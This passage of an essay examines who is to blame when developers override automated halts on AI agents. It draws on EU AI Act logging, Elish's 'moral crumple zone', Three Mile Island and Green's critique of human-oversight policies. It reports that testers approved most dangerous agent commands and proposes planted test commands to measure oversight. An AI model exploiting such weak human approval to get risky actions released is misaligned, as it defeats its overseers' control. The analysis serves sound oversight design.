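The record is fair to the developer who released the halt only if it includes what they could see. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, timestamps and errors are insufficient, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or from the way people exercised oversight. A log of overrides should therefore store the halt message exactly as it appeared. It could also record how long the developer took and how many other halts they had handled that day. This would help an investigator tell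 a careless decision from one that most people would have got wrong, although companies could also misuse the data to monitor their staff.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people often take the blame for automated systems they barely control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares them to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame in a similar way, but this protects the technology's reputation rather than a person.

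One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Cooling water was escaping through a valve that had stuck open, but a control room light suggested the valve was closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Emergency pumps started automatically, and the operators reduced the pumps' flow because another misleading instrument reading made them think the reactor had too much water. Much of the blame fell on the operators, although the plant's design had given them a false picture.

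An override can put a developer in the same position. If a designer builds a system with vague messages and many false stops, the developer is likely to wrongly override a halt, yet the log will contain only the developer's name. Requiring a reason could make this worse, because the developer's decision then appears carefully considered.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), technology policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies. Some prohibit fully automated decisions, some require that officials be able to override the algorithm, and some demand that human involvement be "meaningful". Green argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, so the policies can make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable while shifting the blame for its errors to front-line staff.

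The experiments on approving agents' commands support part of this argument. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands, but people in another experiment did much better with fuller prompts. The evidence therefore counts against poorly designed oversight more than against oversight in general.

Green proposes that before an agency relies on people to oversee an algorithm, it should have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that people can oversee it as planned. For overrides, a company could gather this evidence by planting test commands. If developers release most of these commands, the company has no good grounds for blaming the next developer who does the same.

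Companies can become crumple zones too. Under the EU Act, a deployer must suspend a system when it has reason to suspect a risk, but Perez points out that the deployer cannot inspect the model and depends on the provider's instructions. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, even though the original provider may still run the underlying model and so be better able to stop the system.

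### Who answers for a false stop

If a halt cannot be overridden, no developer can release the deletion, so nobody can blame a developer for releasing it. Whoever designed the rule becomes responsible for the decision. This is often fairer, because the designer can study thousands of past halts before deciding, while the developer may have a few seconds.

A designer who prevents people from overriding a halt must answer for the false stops. The Pennsylvania alert delayed drugs that patients needed, even though clinicians could override it by phone. If its designers had removed that option, they would have had a stronger duty to look for the affected patients and correct the rule.

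The law does little to enforce this responsibility. Perez finds that AI laws do not settle who is liable for a wrongful interruption. Among the proposals he examined, only SB 1047 and the AI Kill Switch Act accounted for the harm a shutdown can cause. Designers therefore still have an incentive to make halts too strict.

A company can correct some of this itself by naming an owner for every halt that developers cannot release. The owner would have to answer complaints about false stops within a fixed time and publish how often the halt was wrong. If a migration stopped halfway at three in the morning, the developer would know whom to call, and the log would list both their names.
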